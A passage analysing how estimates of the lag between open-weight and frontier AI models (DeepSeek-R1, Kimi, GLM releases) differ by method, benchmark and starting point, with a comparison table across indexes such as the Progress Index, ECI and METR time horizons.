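Epoch AI's three-month estimate from October 2025 and its four-month estimate from May 2026 were averaged in different ways, so comparing them can't answer this. The next table compares only figures produced by the same method. Its ECI row applies the "next above" rule to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Method | 2025 starting point | Later result | Change |
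| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Index, next above | DeepSeek-R1, January: 130 days | Kimi K3: 95 days; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 | Shorter |
| ECI, next above | DeepSeek-R1, January: 1.1 months | Kimi K2.6: 5.0 months; Kimi K3: 4.4 | Longer |
| METR time horizons | DeepSeek-R1, January: about 4 months | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: 7–8 months | Longer |
| WeirdML team's 17 benchmarks | Low point around January | Higher by May 2026, on private and public tests | Longer |
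| AISI's cyber tests | Models from January to September: 6–10 months | GLM-5.2, June 2026: 4–7 months | Shorter |
| Dborin's average of 18 measures | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months | Flat |

The first two rows use the same rule and the same starting model but show opposite trends. Counting back Raschka's 130 days gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, so DeepSeek-R1 can't have scored higher than o1-preview on the Progress Index. It did score higher on the ECI, so that count starts from the full version of o1, released in December. A modest difference in how the two indexes score one model moves the start of the count by more than three months, which is enough to reverse the trend.

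January 2025 is also an unusual starting point. AISI found that the gap had been narrowing for the previous year and a half, and that whether it widened or narrowed afterwards depended on the test. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier on several measures, so a return to a more typical lag would look like a widening gap. If the comparison starts one month earlier, with DeepSeek-V3, the lag on the ECI rises only from 3.5 months to between 4.4 and 5.0, while yaroslavvb's estimate of the lag falls from 9.8 months to 3.4.

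Estimates also depend on the type of skill measured. Dborin's average is flat because a sharp fall in coding offsets rises on most other measures. METR's results and the 17-benchmark comparison suggest that open-weight models lost ground on long tasks and private tests after DeepSeek-R1. Neither includes Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't show whether that continued in the second half of 2026.

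The few repeated measurements in 2026 don't show a clear rise in the lag. The release-day lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, and from 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6 to 4.4 for Kimi K3 on the ECI. On yaroslavvb's chart, it rose from 2.2 months for V4 Pro to 3.4 for GLM-5.2. CAISI's cyber estimate was about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Each comparison depends on only two open-weight models, and the timing of a single closed release could easily account for a month's difference.
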